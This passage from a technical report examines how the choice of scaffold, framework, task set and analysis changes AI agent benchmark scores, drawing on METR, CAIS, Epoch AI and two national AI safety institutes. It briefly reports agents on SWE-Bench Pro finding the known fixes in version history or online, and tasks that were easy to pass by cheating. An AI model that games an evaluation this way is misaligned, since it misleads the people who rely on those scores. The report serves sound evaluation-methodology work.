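V_model×scaffold   some models suit some scaffolds
V_rest             everything else, including chance
```

The numerator contains the differences between models that would appear under both scaffolds. The denominator also includes differences that depend on the scaffold or on chance. A value near 1 means the models would rank almost identically under both scaffolds, and a value near 0 means one ranking barely helps predict the other.

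The researchers estimated these variances from whether each run passed or failed. For the nine benchmarks on the Princeton leaderboard, R ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The 95% intervals are wide, at 0.004 to 0.577 for the lowest value and 0.631 to 0.947 for the highest. Wide intervals are expected because six of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds and the other three had three. The lowest and highest values clearly differ, but the exact values are too uncertain to be given much weight.

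Two scaffolds can give different scores even when R is high, because the formula leaves out any effect that a scaffold has on all models equally, which can't change the ranking. On CORE-Bench Hard, the benchmark with the highest R, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% in one scaffold and 35.6% in another. For a safety decision with a fixed threshold, the level of the score usually matters more than the ranking. Hardy and colleagues found that the level was substantially less reliable than the ranking on every benchmark.

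The researchers also found that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without changing its average score. They estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varied more with the scaffold than with the model, but only about even odds that average performance did. The estimate for average performance weakens the claim that scaffolds explain more of the variation in scores than models do, because it comes from much of the same data, analyzed with a different statistical method.

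Two scaffolds can each solve 30 of 50 tasks but have as few as ten solved tasks in common. In a hacking evaluation, the original agent might have solved the tasks that require finding a new flaw while the rebuilt one solved only routine tasks. The matching scores would then be falsely reassuring, and only a task-by-task comparison would reveal the difference.

Adding more tasks of the same kind does little to stabilize model rankings. In the study's projections, even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the rankings' reliability by at most about 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. More tasks make the results depend less on which tasks were picked, but they don't reduce the uncertainty from testing only two scaffolds.

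### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR has the best evidence that swapping scaffolds can make little difference. Sceptics had suggested that its time horizons were too low because it used its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, rather than commercial products refined for software engineering. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. In February 2026 it reported results for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex.

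METR modified the commercial scaffolds to add messages about the remaining token budget and to retry requests that timed out. It then read the trajectories of tasks on which these scaffolds had done much worse than its own. Some correct answers had been marked wrong because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them.

METR compared time horizons using the bootstrap, which recalculates an estimate on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what one would expect if they were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant.

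METR also checked whether it had given the commercial scaffolds too few tokens. Opus 4.5's performance in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens. METR repeated the measurement with a budget of 32 million, and the preliminary estimate barely changed.

Some failures fit METR's view that the commercial scaffolds are mostly for interactive use. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a report that offered further help, even though there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks that small changes, such as prompts against giving up early, could moderately improve both scaffolds. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex. GPT-5-Codex might use Codex much better, but METR doubts that using it would more than double the time horizon.

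The results don't prove that the scaffolds are equivalent. Suppose an agent's success rate falls by 15 points each time task length doubles. A better scaffold that raised success by 10 points would extend the time horizon by about 60%. METR's estimates can be too imprecise to detect such a change, as the interval of 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol in the previous section suggests. Using the same tasks for both scaffolds makes the comparison more precise, but it could still miss a gain of the size seen on SWE-Bench Pro. However, METR had seen no major improvement in earlier trials with other Claude and OpenAI models, and the result for Opus 4.5 doesn't favor either scaffold.

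### Why some swaps matter more than others

Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 10 points higher with Claude Code on both SWE-Bench Pro and SpatialBench, but showed no measurable gain on METR's tasks. Since the model and the commercial scaffold were nominally the same in all three cases, the difference probably comes from the tasks or from the scaffolds that Claude Code was compared with. METR's simple ReAct scaffold let the agent work through millions of tokens, while SpatialBench's base agent usually finished after two or three steps.

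Scores seem to change most when one of the two scaffolds hinders the model, as the generalist scaffold probably did with OpenAI's models. Differences between scaffolds that both work well are usually smaller. For example, Vats and Golev found gaps of 0 to 8 points on Terminal-Bench Pro. A seriously flawed rebuild could therefore lower a score by tens of points, while a sound rebuild that differs in style might change it by ten or less. Specialised fields may be an exception, since Latch beat Claude Code by 13.6 points.

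Weaker models may depend more on the scaffold, as Epoch AI claims. SpatialBench offers some support, since Claude Code raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 16.8 points and the stronger Opus 4.5's by 9.7. But the scaffold can also affect the scores of newer and stronger models. As described earlier, GPT-5.4 solved only 20 of 39 tasks in CORE-Agent but almost all of them in Codex CLI.

Another possible cause is that companies adapt their models and scaffolds to each other. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust the scaffold to Claude's strengths. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, but a scaffold that was good for every model would produce the same result. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to run companies' models in each other's scaffolds. If adaptation matters, an outside team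 with a neutral scaffold would tend to underestimate what a model can do in its maker's product.

In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, although METR had not optimised either scaffold for a particular model family. This suggests that the better scaffold can depend on the model even without such optimisation.

Small samples can make scaffold effects look larger or smaller than they are. The largest of many gaps, each measured with a single run on 50 tasks, will be partly due to luck. A small test can also miss a real difference. To detect a five-point gap between two scores near 50%, a team would need about 800 tasks with one run each per scaffold, assuming results in the two scaffolds were independent. It would need fewer if the same tasks tended to pass in both, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, and most of the benchmarks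 in this section have far fewer.

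## METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

METR replaced Vivaria, the evaluation framework it wrote in 2023, with Inspect, from the UK's AISI, and published a comparison of the scores before and after. In January 2026, it released Time Horizon 1.1, a new set of time-horizon estimates that uses Inspect and more tasks. METR's *Vivaria* page now recommends Inspect for new projects, although Vivaria still works and its code is public.

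### Three changes at once

An agent written for Vivaria has to be adapted to run in Inspect. METR's *Comparison with Inspect*, last updated in August 2024, explains that Vivaria runs the agent's code inside the task's container, whereas Inspect runs the agent outside and gives it a sandbox for executing commands. Vivaria also had built-in support for choosing among several proposed actions, as Triframe does. Inspect had no such feature at the time, and its token limits were still in development. A "task" in Inspect is a group of what Vivaria calls tasks, so an average "per task" could mean two different things.

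The scaffolds changed along with the framework. METR mainly used Triframe and Modular under Vivaria, and Triframe and ReAct under Inspect. It describes Modular as very similar to ReAct, but their prompts and error messages could still differ. METR also chooses a scaffold for each model on a small development set of tasks and adjusts it to remove spurious failures, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The adjustments for a given model could therefore have differed before and after the move.

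The third change was to the tasks. METR added 73 and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228, and it revised another 53. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to pass by cheating. For 26 of the revised tasks, METR changed the estimate of how long a human needs, which can change a model's time horizon even if the agent does the same work. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

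### The same tasks in both frameworks

To separate the effect of changing the software from the effect of changing the tasks, METR compared five models' results on the old tasks in both frameworks. The table gives their time horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | +5% |
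| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) | −7% |

The models rank in the same order in both frameworks, but the gaps between their time horizons change. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is 1.3 times o3's under Vivaria and 2.1 times o3's under Inspect. As with the scaffold swaps in the previous section, no single correction would fit every model.

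METR then ran three of the models on the new tasks in both frameworks. Together with the first comparison, this gives four time horizons for each model, again in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the new tasks, the two frameworks' estimates differ by at most three minutes. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and random noise, and a relatively small share to the new software.

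That conclusion fits o3 on the new tasks but is less clear for GPT-4o. Changing only the framework lowers GPT-4o's time horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, changing only the tasks lowers it to about 6, and changing both lowers it to about 5. Whichever change comes first therefore seems to account for most of the drop. Moving to Inspect lowers o3's time horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raises it by 3% on the new ones. This may be because wording and error messages matter more on confusing tasks, some of which METR had since rewritten or removed, but it could also be chance.

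Changing the tasks can change a model's measured time horizon even when the framework stays the same. METR ran an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks under Vivaria, shortly before the model became unavailable. Its time horizon fell 35%, from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes.

### Paired tests

METR also compared the underlying success rates with paired t-tests. For each model, it calculated the difference between the two frameworks' success rates on every task, then tested whether the average difference was further from zero than chance would explain. Pairing the results by task keeps large differences in task difficulty from obscuring a small effect of the framework.

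GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, and METR reported no significant difference for the other three models. If the framework made no difference and the five tests were independent, two or more would be significant only about 2% of the time. METR considers the result reasonable evidence that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and performed slightly better with Vivaria's version.

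Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate did not differ significantly between Vivaria and Inspect, but its time horizon rose by 34% with the move to Inspect. The t-test averages the differences in success rate over all the tasks, while the time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve crosses 50% success, so a few extra successes on long tasks can raise it a lot.

GPT-4o's 35% drop on the old tasks, from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, may also exaggerate the loss of ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a human between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Both of GPT-4o's estimates lie in this range, so the difference between them may reflect only a small change in ability.

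METR ran a second set of paired tests comparing the frameworks on each task across the models. Average success was higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and under Inspect on 31. If each of these 82 tasks were equally likely to favour either framework, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. METR thinks GPT-4o and o3 probably account for the imbalance.

Three of the 82 tasks showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about four at the usual 5% level, so this is not evidence that the move broke particular tasks. But a test based on five models can detect only large and consistent differences, so it could have missed others. METR inspected the outlying tasks and found no systematic pattern.

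METR had its original code, all of its tasks and staff who had worked with both frameworks, and its results still differed between the two by an amount that depended on the model. An outside team with only a written description would probably see differences at least as large. The comparison doesn't show what caused the differences, because METR changed the framework and parts of the scaffold at the same time. METR also ported its agents instead of rebuilding them, so the comparison doesn't test whether a written description would have been enough to recreate them.

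### Why the confidence intervals are a weak check

Every Inspect estimate in the five-model comparison lies inside the corresponding Vivaria interval. This is limited evidence of agreement because, according to METR, the intervals overstate the variation between repeated runs.

METR calculates the intervals with a bootstrap that resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task. The intervals therefore include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which METR considers the main source of uncertainty in the estimates (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). But both frameworks ran the same tasks, so the choice of tasks can't explain a gap between them. An interval for comparing the frameworks should leave that uncertainty out and would be much narrower.

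Under Vivaria, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from less than two hours to more than 21, so an Inspect estimate of half or four times the Vivaria estimate would still have fallen inside it. GPT-4o's Inspect estimate also lies within its Vivaria interval, even though the paired test found a significant difference between the two.

The new tasks made the intervals somewhat narrower. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

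### Nineteen models without a new estimate

METR produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier data. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the scaffold's tool calls. METR skipped others because they were far from the best available at release and so unlikely to affect the trend. Two of the 14, the early GPT-4 version and o1-preview, had run on the new tasks under Vivaria before their developer withdrew them, so only 12 models have a new estimate from Inspect.

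The gaps complicate comparisons over time. METR reports that time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019 in both the old and new data. But the new trend line reuses the old estimates for the three earliest models, so the two lines share some data points. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days with the old data to 131 with the new, and the two estimates use overlapping but different sets of models.

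METR attributes the faster trend mostly to new tasks with a slightly different spread of difficulty. Changing the framework could also steepen a trend by lowering older models' scores and raising newer ones'. GPT-4o's drop and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise on the old tasks fit that pattern, but the score of Claude Opus 4.5, the newest of the five, fell slightly. The small differences on the new tasks also suggest that the framework contributed little.

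Outsiders can't repeat the whole comparison, because only about 15% of the tasks are public. The suite has also kept changing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

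### A correction with no new runs

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and didn't require rerunning any agents.

METR turns passes and failures into a time horizon by fitting a curve for each model:

```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

t = time the task takes a skilled human
h = 50% time horizon
β = steepness of the curve

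before the correction:   choose h and β to maximise  10·L − β²
after the correction:    choose h and β to maximise  L

L = weighted log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits the results
```

The term −β² is a penalty on steep curves. Statisticians often add such penalties, a practice called regularization, to keep a model from fitting noise. Here it made every curve slightly too shallow. (METR's current code technically keeps the penalty but makes it too small to matter.)

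A shallower curve has opposite effects on the time horizons of strong and weak models. Suppose a strong model passes 80% of four-hour tasks. If the fitted curve goes through that point, a steepness of 1.2 gives a time horizon of about 12.7 hours, while a steepness of 1.0 gives 16 hours, because a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model that passes only 20% of four-hour tasks, the same change in steepness lowers the time horizon from about 1.3 hours to 1 hour. The penalty thus inflated the estimates for the strongest models and tended to reduce those for the weakest, which made progress look faster.

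Aigazine reported METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. After the correction, METR put it at 11 hours and 59 minutes, about 17% lower. If an outside team had repeated METR's runs perfectly in February but fitted the curve without the penalty, it would have found a similar gap and might have searched the scaffold for the cause. The January comparison of frameworks also predates the correction, but its conclusions should largely hold because METR used the same faulty formula for both columns.

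An agent that improves on easy tasks can get a lower estimated time horizon because of how the curve is fitted. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The agent had actually failed some very easy tasks, and those failures made the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A rebuilt scaffold that only stopped parsing errors on easy tasks could therefore lower a strong model's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon nearly doubled in the same test, so reporting both figures would help readers recognize this effect.

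Other reasonable analysis choices change the results at least as much as the correction does. Using alternative curves lowers recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks cuts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because it did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

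Outsiders can test such choices because METR publishes its data and analysis code. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the uncertainty in the human completion times. Counting failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28–47%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A safety threshold defined by a fixed time horizon would therefore be much more sensitive to analysis choices than a forecast based on the trend.

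## Separate teams building the same evaluation

METR moved its own agents between frameworks and could consult the original code throughout. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea came closer to a rebuild. They agreed on a set of tests, and then each wrote its own software to run them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) compares the results.

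### One set of tests, two pipelines

The study tested whether agents leak sensitive information during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. Each institute designed six of the 12 scenarios. In one, an assistant has to arrange a meeting between two companies and email everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting include a reminder, meant only for staff of the assistant's employer, that the employer may sue the other company.

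The institutes wrote yes-or-no criteria for every scenario. Correctness criteria cover whether the agent did the job, such as booking the right time. Safety criteria cover whether the agent kept information from people who shouldn't have it. A run is fully successful only if it meets all the criteria. The study measures task success and data handling, not a dangerous capability, so it is relevant to capability thresholds only for what it shows about rebuilding an evaluation.

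Both institutes tested the same three models, labelled A, B and C in the study, and used a fourth, Model D, to play the human user and judge the runs. Each institute wrote a ReAct loop and ran every scenario ten times per model, for a total of 720 runs. Their pipelines differed as follows.

| Component | Singapore | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Written in-house | Built on Inspect |
| Limit per run | 60 steps | 150 messages |
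| Simulated user | Takes turns with the agent in conversation | A tool that the agent calls when it has a question |
| Tools | Imitations of real services, or services run locally | Live services, or services run locally |
| Runs that hit the limit | 17, left out of the results | None |

Inspect's 150-message limit is hard to compare with Singapore's step limit because Inspect counts every message from the user, the model and the tools. If each step produces one model message and one tool result, 150 messages allow about 75 steps, a quarter more than Singapore's limit. Steps with several tool calls would use up the messages sooner. Baek and colleagues point out the mismatch but say both limits were mainly meant to prevent endless runs.

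The institutes could ask each other questions, which an outside team with only a paper cannot do. They also deliberately kept the differences between their pipelines to observe the same data-handling problems under different conditions. As a result, the study can show how much the two pipelines' results differ but can't isolate the effect of any one difference between them.

### Similar counts, with one exception

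The table gives the number of runs that met every correctness and safety criterion.

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's pipeline | Korea's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | A | 10 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Singapore's | B | 35 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Singapore's | C | 14 of 60 | 16 of 60 |
| Korea's | A | 12 of 56 | 12 of 60 |
| Korea's | B | 20 of 55 | 19 of 60 |
| Korea's | C | 10 of 52 | 11 of 60 |

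Five of the six pairs differ by two successful runs or fewer. The exception is Model B on the Singapore scenarios, which succeeded in 58% of runs in one pipeline and 35% in the other. (A later section tests whether chance could explain this.)

Baek and colleagues conclude that the scores varied despite attempts to align the two environments, and that this shows how difficult it is to reproduce results with independently built pipelines. The counts suggest that the difficulty varied by model, since the two institutes got almost the same results for Model A.

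The study's main safety findings also held in both pipelines. In one Singapore scenario, a pushy customer asks about a delayed laptop and demands suppliers' names and prices, which the agent is not allowed to reveal. Model B met all the safety criteria in every run in both pipelines. Models A and C met at least 93% of the correctness criteria but only 43% to 58% of the safety criteria, so both institutes would have concluded that Model B was the safer choice for this scenario.

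### Why Model B did worse in Korea's pipeline

On the Singapore scenarios, Model B met every applicable safety criterion in all 60 runs in Singapore's pipeline and in 59 of 60 in Korea's, so the 23-point gap in successful runs comes from correctness. Model B met 292 of 320 correctness criteria in Singapore's pipeline and 274 in Korea's, a difference of less than six percentage points. The gap in successful runs is larger because a single missed criterion fails the whole run. Most of the failed runs must have missed just one, since there were 28 misses in 25 failed runs in Singapore's pipeline and 46 in 39 in Korea's.

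A small, repeated omission could therefore explain the whole gap. The published percentages imply that six of the 18 additional misses came from the delayed-laptop scenario, but the study doesn't identify which criteria Model B missed.

The safety results suggest that agents skipped more steps in Korea's pipeline than in Singapore's. Judges marked a safety criterion "not applicable" if the agent never took the step that could have caused a leak. For example, an agent that never sends an email can't reveal a password in it, but it may also fail a correctness criterion. On the Singapore scenarios, the share of safety criteria marked "not applicable" was higher in Korea's pipeline, at 12.8% compared with 2.1% for Model A, 5.5% compared with 0% for Model B, and 6.2% compared with 2.4% for Model C.

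The simulated user might be responsible. In Singapore's pipeline, the user replies as part of the conversation and can ask for something the agent has missed. In Korea's, the user replies only when the agent calls the right tool, so an agent that mistakenly stops before the task is done gets no such reminder. This would fit the pattern, but nobody has tested it by changing only the user's role.

The judge could also have contributed to the gap, even though both institutes used the same judge model and criteria. Human reviewers checked about a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's pipeline and 95.6% in Korea's. For Model B's Korean runs of the Singapore scenarios, they disagreed with two of 61 verdicts. At that rate, they would dispute about 20 of all 610 verdicts, slightly more than the 18 additional misses. But two cases are weak evidence, and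 the disputed verdicts could explain the gap only if nearly all of them were wrongly harsh about correctness.

Some disagreements were about how to read a criterion. In one run, the agent was supposed to summarise a list of software issues and remove sensitive data, but it read only the issue titles. The judge counted this as safe handling, but the human reviewer chose "not applicable" because the agent had never seen the sensitive data. Two teams with the same written criteria could easily adopt different rules for such cases.

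### Runs that one pipeline left out

On the Korean scenarios, the models' ranking by correctness differed between the two pipelines. In Singapore's pipeline, Model B met the largest share of correctness criteria (93.5%), followed by C (89.7%) and A (86.4%). In Korea's pipeline, A came first (90.2%), followed by B (84.5%) and C (74.2%).

Part of this change comes from the 17 runs that Singapore's pipeline stopped at the step limit. The study excludes these runs from the results, so a model's failure to finish does not lower its score. For each model, the excluded runs account for an average of exactly six missing correctness criteria, which suggests that they all came from the same scenario. It was probably the one in which the agent has to book a flight on a website, because that scenario had the longest runs. At least one model averaged 59 turns on it, and the limit was 60.

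The next table shows the share of runs on the Korean scenarios that met every correctness criterion. The middle column shows Singapore's figures recalculated with unfinished runs counted as failures.

| Model | Singapore, as published | Singapore, unfinished runs as failures | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71.4% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| B | 74.5% | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| C | 65.4% | 56.7% | 50.0% |

The new counting rule reduces the gap between the pipelines from 7.8 to 1.6 points for Model B and from 15.4 to 6.7 for Model C. For Model A, it turns a gap of 1.4 points into one of 3.3 in the opposite direction. Model C also falls from second to third place by share of criteria if the unfinished runs get no credit, which matches its place in Korea's pipeline. (An unfinished run may have met some criteria, so giving it no credit is harsh.)

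The order of Models A and B still differs between pipelines. In Korea's pipeline, six of Model B's runs and nine of Model C's met no correctness criteria, while none of Model A's runs failed this way. If Model B's six were also flight bookings, with six criteria each, Model B would have met about 93% of the criteria in its other runs, more than Model A's overall 90.2%. The order of these two models may therefore depend on the flight-booking scenario alone, where the agents found the website hard to operate.

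Reporting rules can matter even more on other benchmarks. *Rollout Cards* (2026) scored the same results under different rules. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. An accompanying audit of 50 popular code repositories found that some report failed runs, some drop them, and others include them in the score.

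### Matching a developer's score from outside

Teams outside an AI company usually have only a published score to compare their results with. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, faced this problem when it added SWE-Bench Pro to its public dashboard. CAIS uses the evaluation framework Harbor and runs all models in Terminus 2, which gives them a command line but no specialised tools. To check its setup, it also ran three OpenAI models in Codex, OpenAI's own agent. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares both sets of scores, in percent, with the developers' figures.

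| Model | Terminus 2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | – | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | – | 53.4 |

Switching the OpenAI models from Terminus 2 to Codex recovers 4.2 of the 7.2 missing points for GPT-5.4, 12.4 of 16.1 for the mini version and 14.7 of 15.0 for nano. The scaffold accounts for most of the gap, especially for the smaller models. Model size alone does not explain the scaffold's effect, because CAIS reports an even larger difference of 25% between the two scaffolds for GPT-5, an older full-sized model.

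The other part, the difference between CAIS's Codex runs and OpenAI's figures, ranges from 0.3 to 3.7 points. Chance could produce differences this large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories from three models in two scaffolds and found that scores from single runs of the same agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even with the temperature at zero. Still, all three of CAIS's scores are below OpenAI's, which might reflect a different version of Codex or different hardware. CAIS gave each task eight processors, 16 GB of memory and a time limit of 100 minutes, but it doesn't compare these settings with OpenAI's.

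Running Codex, the developer's own agent, in the same environment showed that the environment was roughly sound. Without those runs, CAIS could not have told whether its GPT-5.4 nano score was 15 points too low because of the scaffold or because of a mistake in its installation. This check is possible only when the developer has released its agent.

Terminus 2 didn't lower the Claude models' scores in the same way. Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points higher than Anthropic reported, and Opus 4.5 scored almost as high as Anthropic reported. As a result, GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' figures but trails it by 6.2 points with Terminus 2.

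### Solutions left where the agent could find them

In its first large runs, CAIS found that some agents could look up the answers. The bugs in SWE-Bench Pro come from real projects, whose developers have already fixed them. With an unrestricted command line, an agent can search the project's version history for the fix or download the corrected code from the internet.

The history was available because the original setup reset each task's project files to their state before the fix but left the later history in place. A faithful rerun would have kept this leak, just as it would have kept the test examples in τ-bench's official prompt.

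CAIS hid the real history, gave the agent a fresh repository with a single commit, and restored the original only for grading. It also blocked five GitHub addresses. CAIS warns that the official Harbor images may still contain the problem and that stronger models may get around its fixes. For example, the block covers only GitHub, so an agent could perhaps get a corrected version from a package index.

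CAIS made these changes before the Codex runs in the table. It published trajectories of agents exploiting the leaks but no scores from before and after the fix, so the leaks' effect on the results is unknown. Part of the remaining 3-point gap for GPT-5.4 could come from leaked solutions if OpenAI's runs left the history accessible, but there is no evidence that they did.

### Epoch AI's second version

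Epoch AI evaluates models on SWE-bench Verified independently of their developers. On 12 February 2026, it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits together and then retested key models. Epoch AI wrote in its *SWE-bench Verified* changelog that performance improved "significantly" but gave no before-and-after scores.

The new scaffold is a simple loop that shows the model how many tokens it has left after each turn. It provides a command line and two editing tools, one modeled on Anthropic's interface and one on OpenAI's. Including both should reduce the kind of disadvantage that OpenAI's models had in Terminus 2. The budget is 2 million new tokens plus 20 million that the provider has cached. Epoch AI says that models reach this limit only in unusual cases, such as when they get stuck in a loop.

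It is less certain how closely the new scores match the developers'. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog post based on a thread by Epoch AI, gives 68% for GPT-5.1, compared with OpenAI's 76.3%. It attributes the whole difference to the scaffold. However, the two evaluations may also have differed in tasks, environment and token limits, and the post describes no experiment that separates the effects of these differences from the scaffold's.

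Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its machines, and it has calculated how much this affects scores. If a model solved all 484 and none of the 16, leaving out the 16 would raise its score by 3.2 points. To get a more realistic figure, Epoch AI took GPT-5 Mini's published results from another scaffold and removed the same tasks. The score fell from 59.9% to 59.8%. Missing tasks therefore can't explain a gap of eight points, although this calculation doesn't measure the effect of the scaffold or the environment.

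Upgrading all three components at once saves time but leaves their separate effects unknown, as happened when METR moved to Inspect. It also breaks the series of scores, and Epoch AI's default graph now shows only results from the new version. Developers may soon publish fewer scores to compare with those results. Eleven days after the upgrade, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead because solutions to SWE-bench Verified had increasingly leaked into training data.

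### Porting scBench to Inspect

scBench comes from the LatchBio team behind SpatialBench and tests the analysis of gene activity in single cells. Of its 394 tasks, 30 are public. The agent receives a data file and has to write its answer to another file, which a fixed program grades. The original evaluation uses mini-swe-agent. An outside contributor ported the 30 tasks to Inspect and, for the early runs, replaced the agent with a simpler loop.

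Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 15 of the 30 tasks in the original setup but averaged nine (30%) in Inspect. The contributor found several differences between the two setups.

| Detail | Original | First version in Inspect | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running Python | Usually a whole script in one command | A separate Python tool that forgot all variables between calls | Lower |
| Limit | 100 steps, or about 200 messages | 100 messages | Lower |
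| Long output | Up to about 1 MB | Cut at 16 KB, without a clear warning | Lower |
| System prompt | A general request to be helpful | Named the field and useful software libraries | Higher |

The Python tool did not keep data between calls, so an agent that loaded the data in one call got an error when it tried to analyse it in the next. This failure was obvious and had nothing to do with the agent's knowledge of biology. The limit involved the same mismatch between steps and messages as in the Singapore–Korea study, but here it cut the agent's allowance roughly in half.

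The prompt would have pushed the score in the other direction. If the port had kept the helpful prompt and corrected only some of the other details, the effects might have cancelled out, producing matching scores even though the agents worked under different conditions. The contributor later aligned the prompts and added an automatic test that compares the port's prompts, tools and resource settings with the original's.

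The contributor also rewrote the grader, which has five types of scoring rule, and had to match small details of the original. For instance, if an agent wrote the number 6420 as text, the new grader had to convert it exactly as the old one did. The marker-gene rule treats "PTPRC" and "ptprc" as the same gene because it ignores capitalization. For cell types, every proportion has to be close enough to the reference, and an answer that omits one type fails the task.

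In one experiment, the grader also accepted answers from the agent's messages when the answer file was missing, which raised the pass rate by about 10%. The contributor dropped this rule to match the original evaluation, which scores such runs as zero, although accepting the answers would arguably test biological analysis better.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole 20-point drop. The contributor ran Claude Haiku five times on the tasks and estimated the variance between repeated attempts at the same task as 0.0933. If Sonnet's attempts vary as much, the standard error of the difference between two single runs on the same 30 tasks is

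```
√(2 × 0.0933 / 30) ≈ 0.079, or about 8 points
```

The drop is about 2.5 times as large. When the contributor ran the original mini-swe-agent inside Inspect, the scores moved closer together. This suggests that the replacement loop caused much of the gap, although there is no published figure for the remaining gap.

### Which gaps have a known cause

In these cases, people could usually trace a gap if they had access to both agents or to the full trajectories.

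| Gap | What explains it |
|---|---|
| Model B, Singapore scenarios: 35 of 60 and 21 of 60 | No known cause; the simulated user and the judge are possibilities |
| Model C, all correctness criteria on Korean scenarios: 65.4% and 50.0% | Over half comes from excluding unfinished runs; the rest is unexplained |
| GPT-5.4 nano, SWE-Bench Pro: 37.4% and 52.4% | Almost entirely the scaffold, but not a known feature of it |
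| GPT-5.4, SWE-Bench Pro: 50.5% and 57.7% | 4.2 points from the scaffold; 3.0 unexplained and possibly chance |
| Epoch AI's scores before and after its upgrade | Scaffold, environments and token limits together |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, scBench: 50% and 30% | Largely the replacement loop; the share of each detail is unknown |

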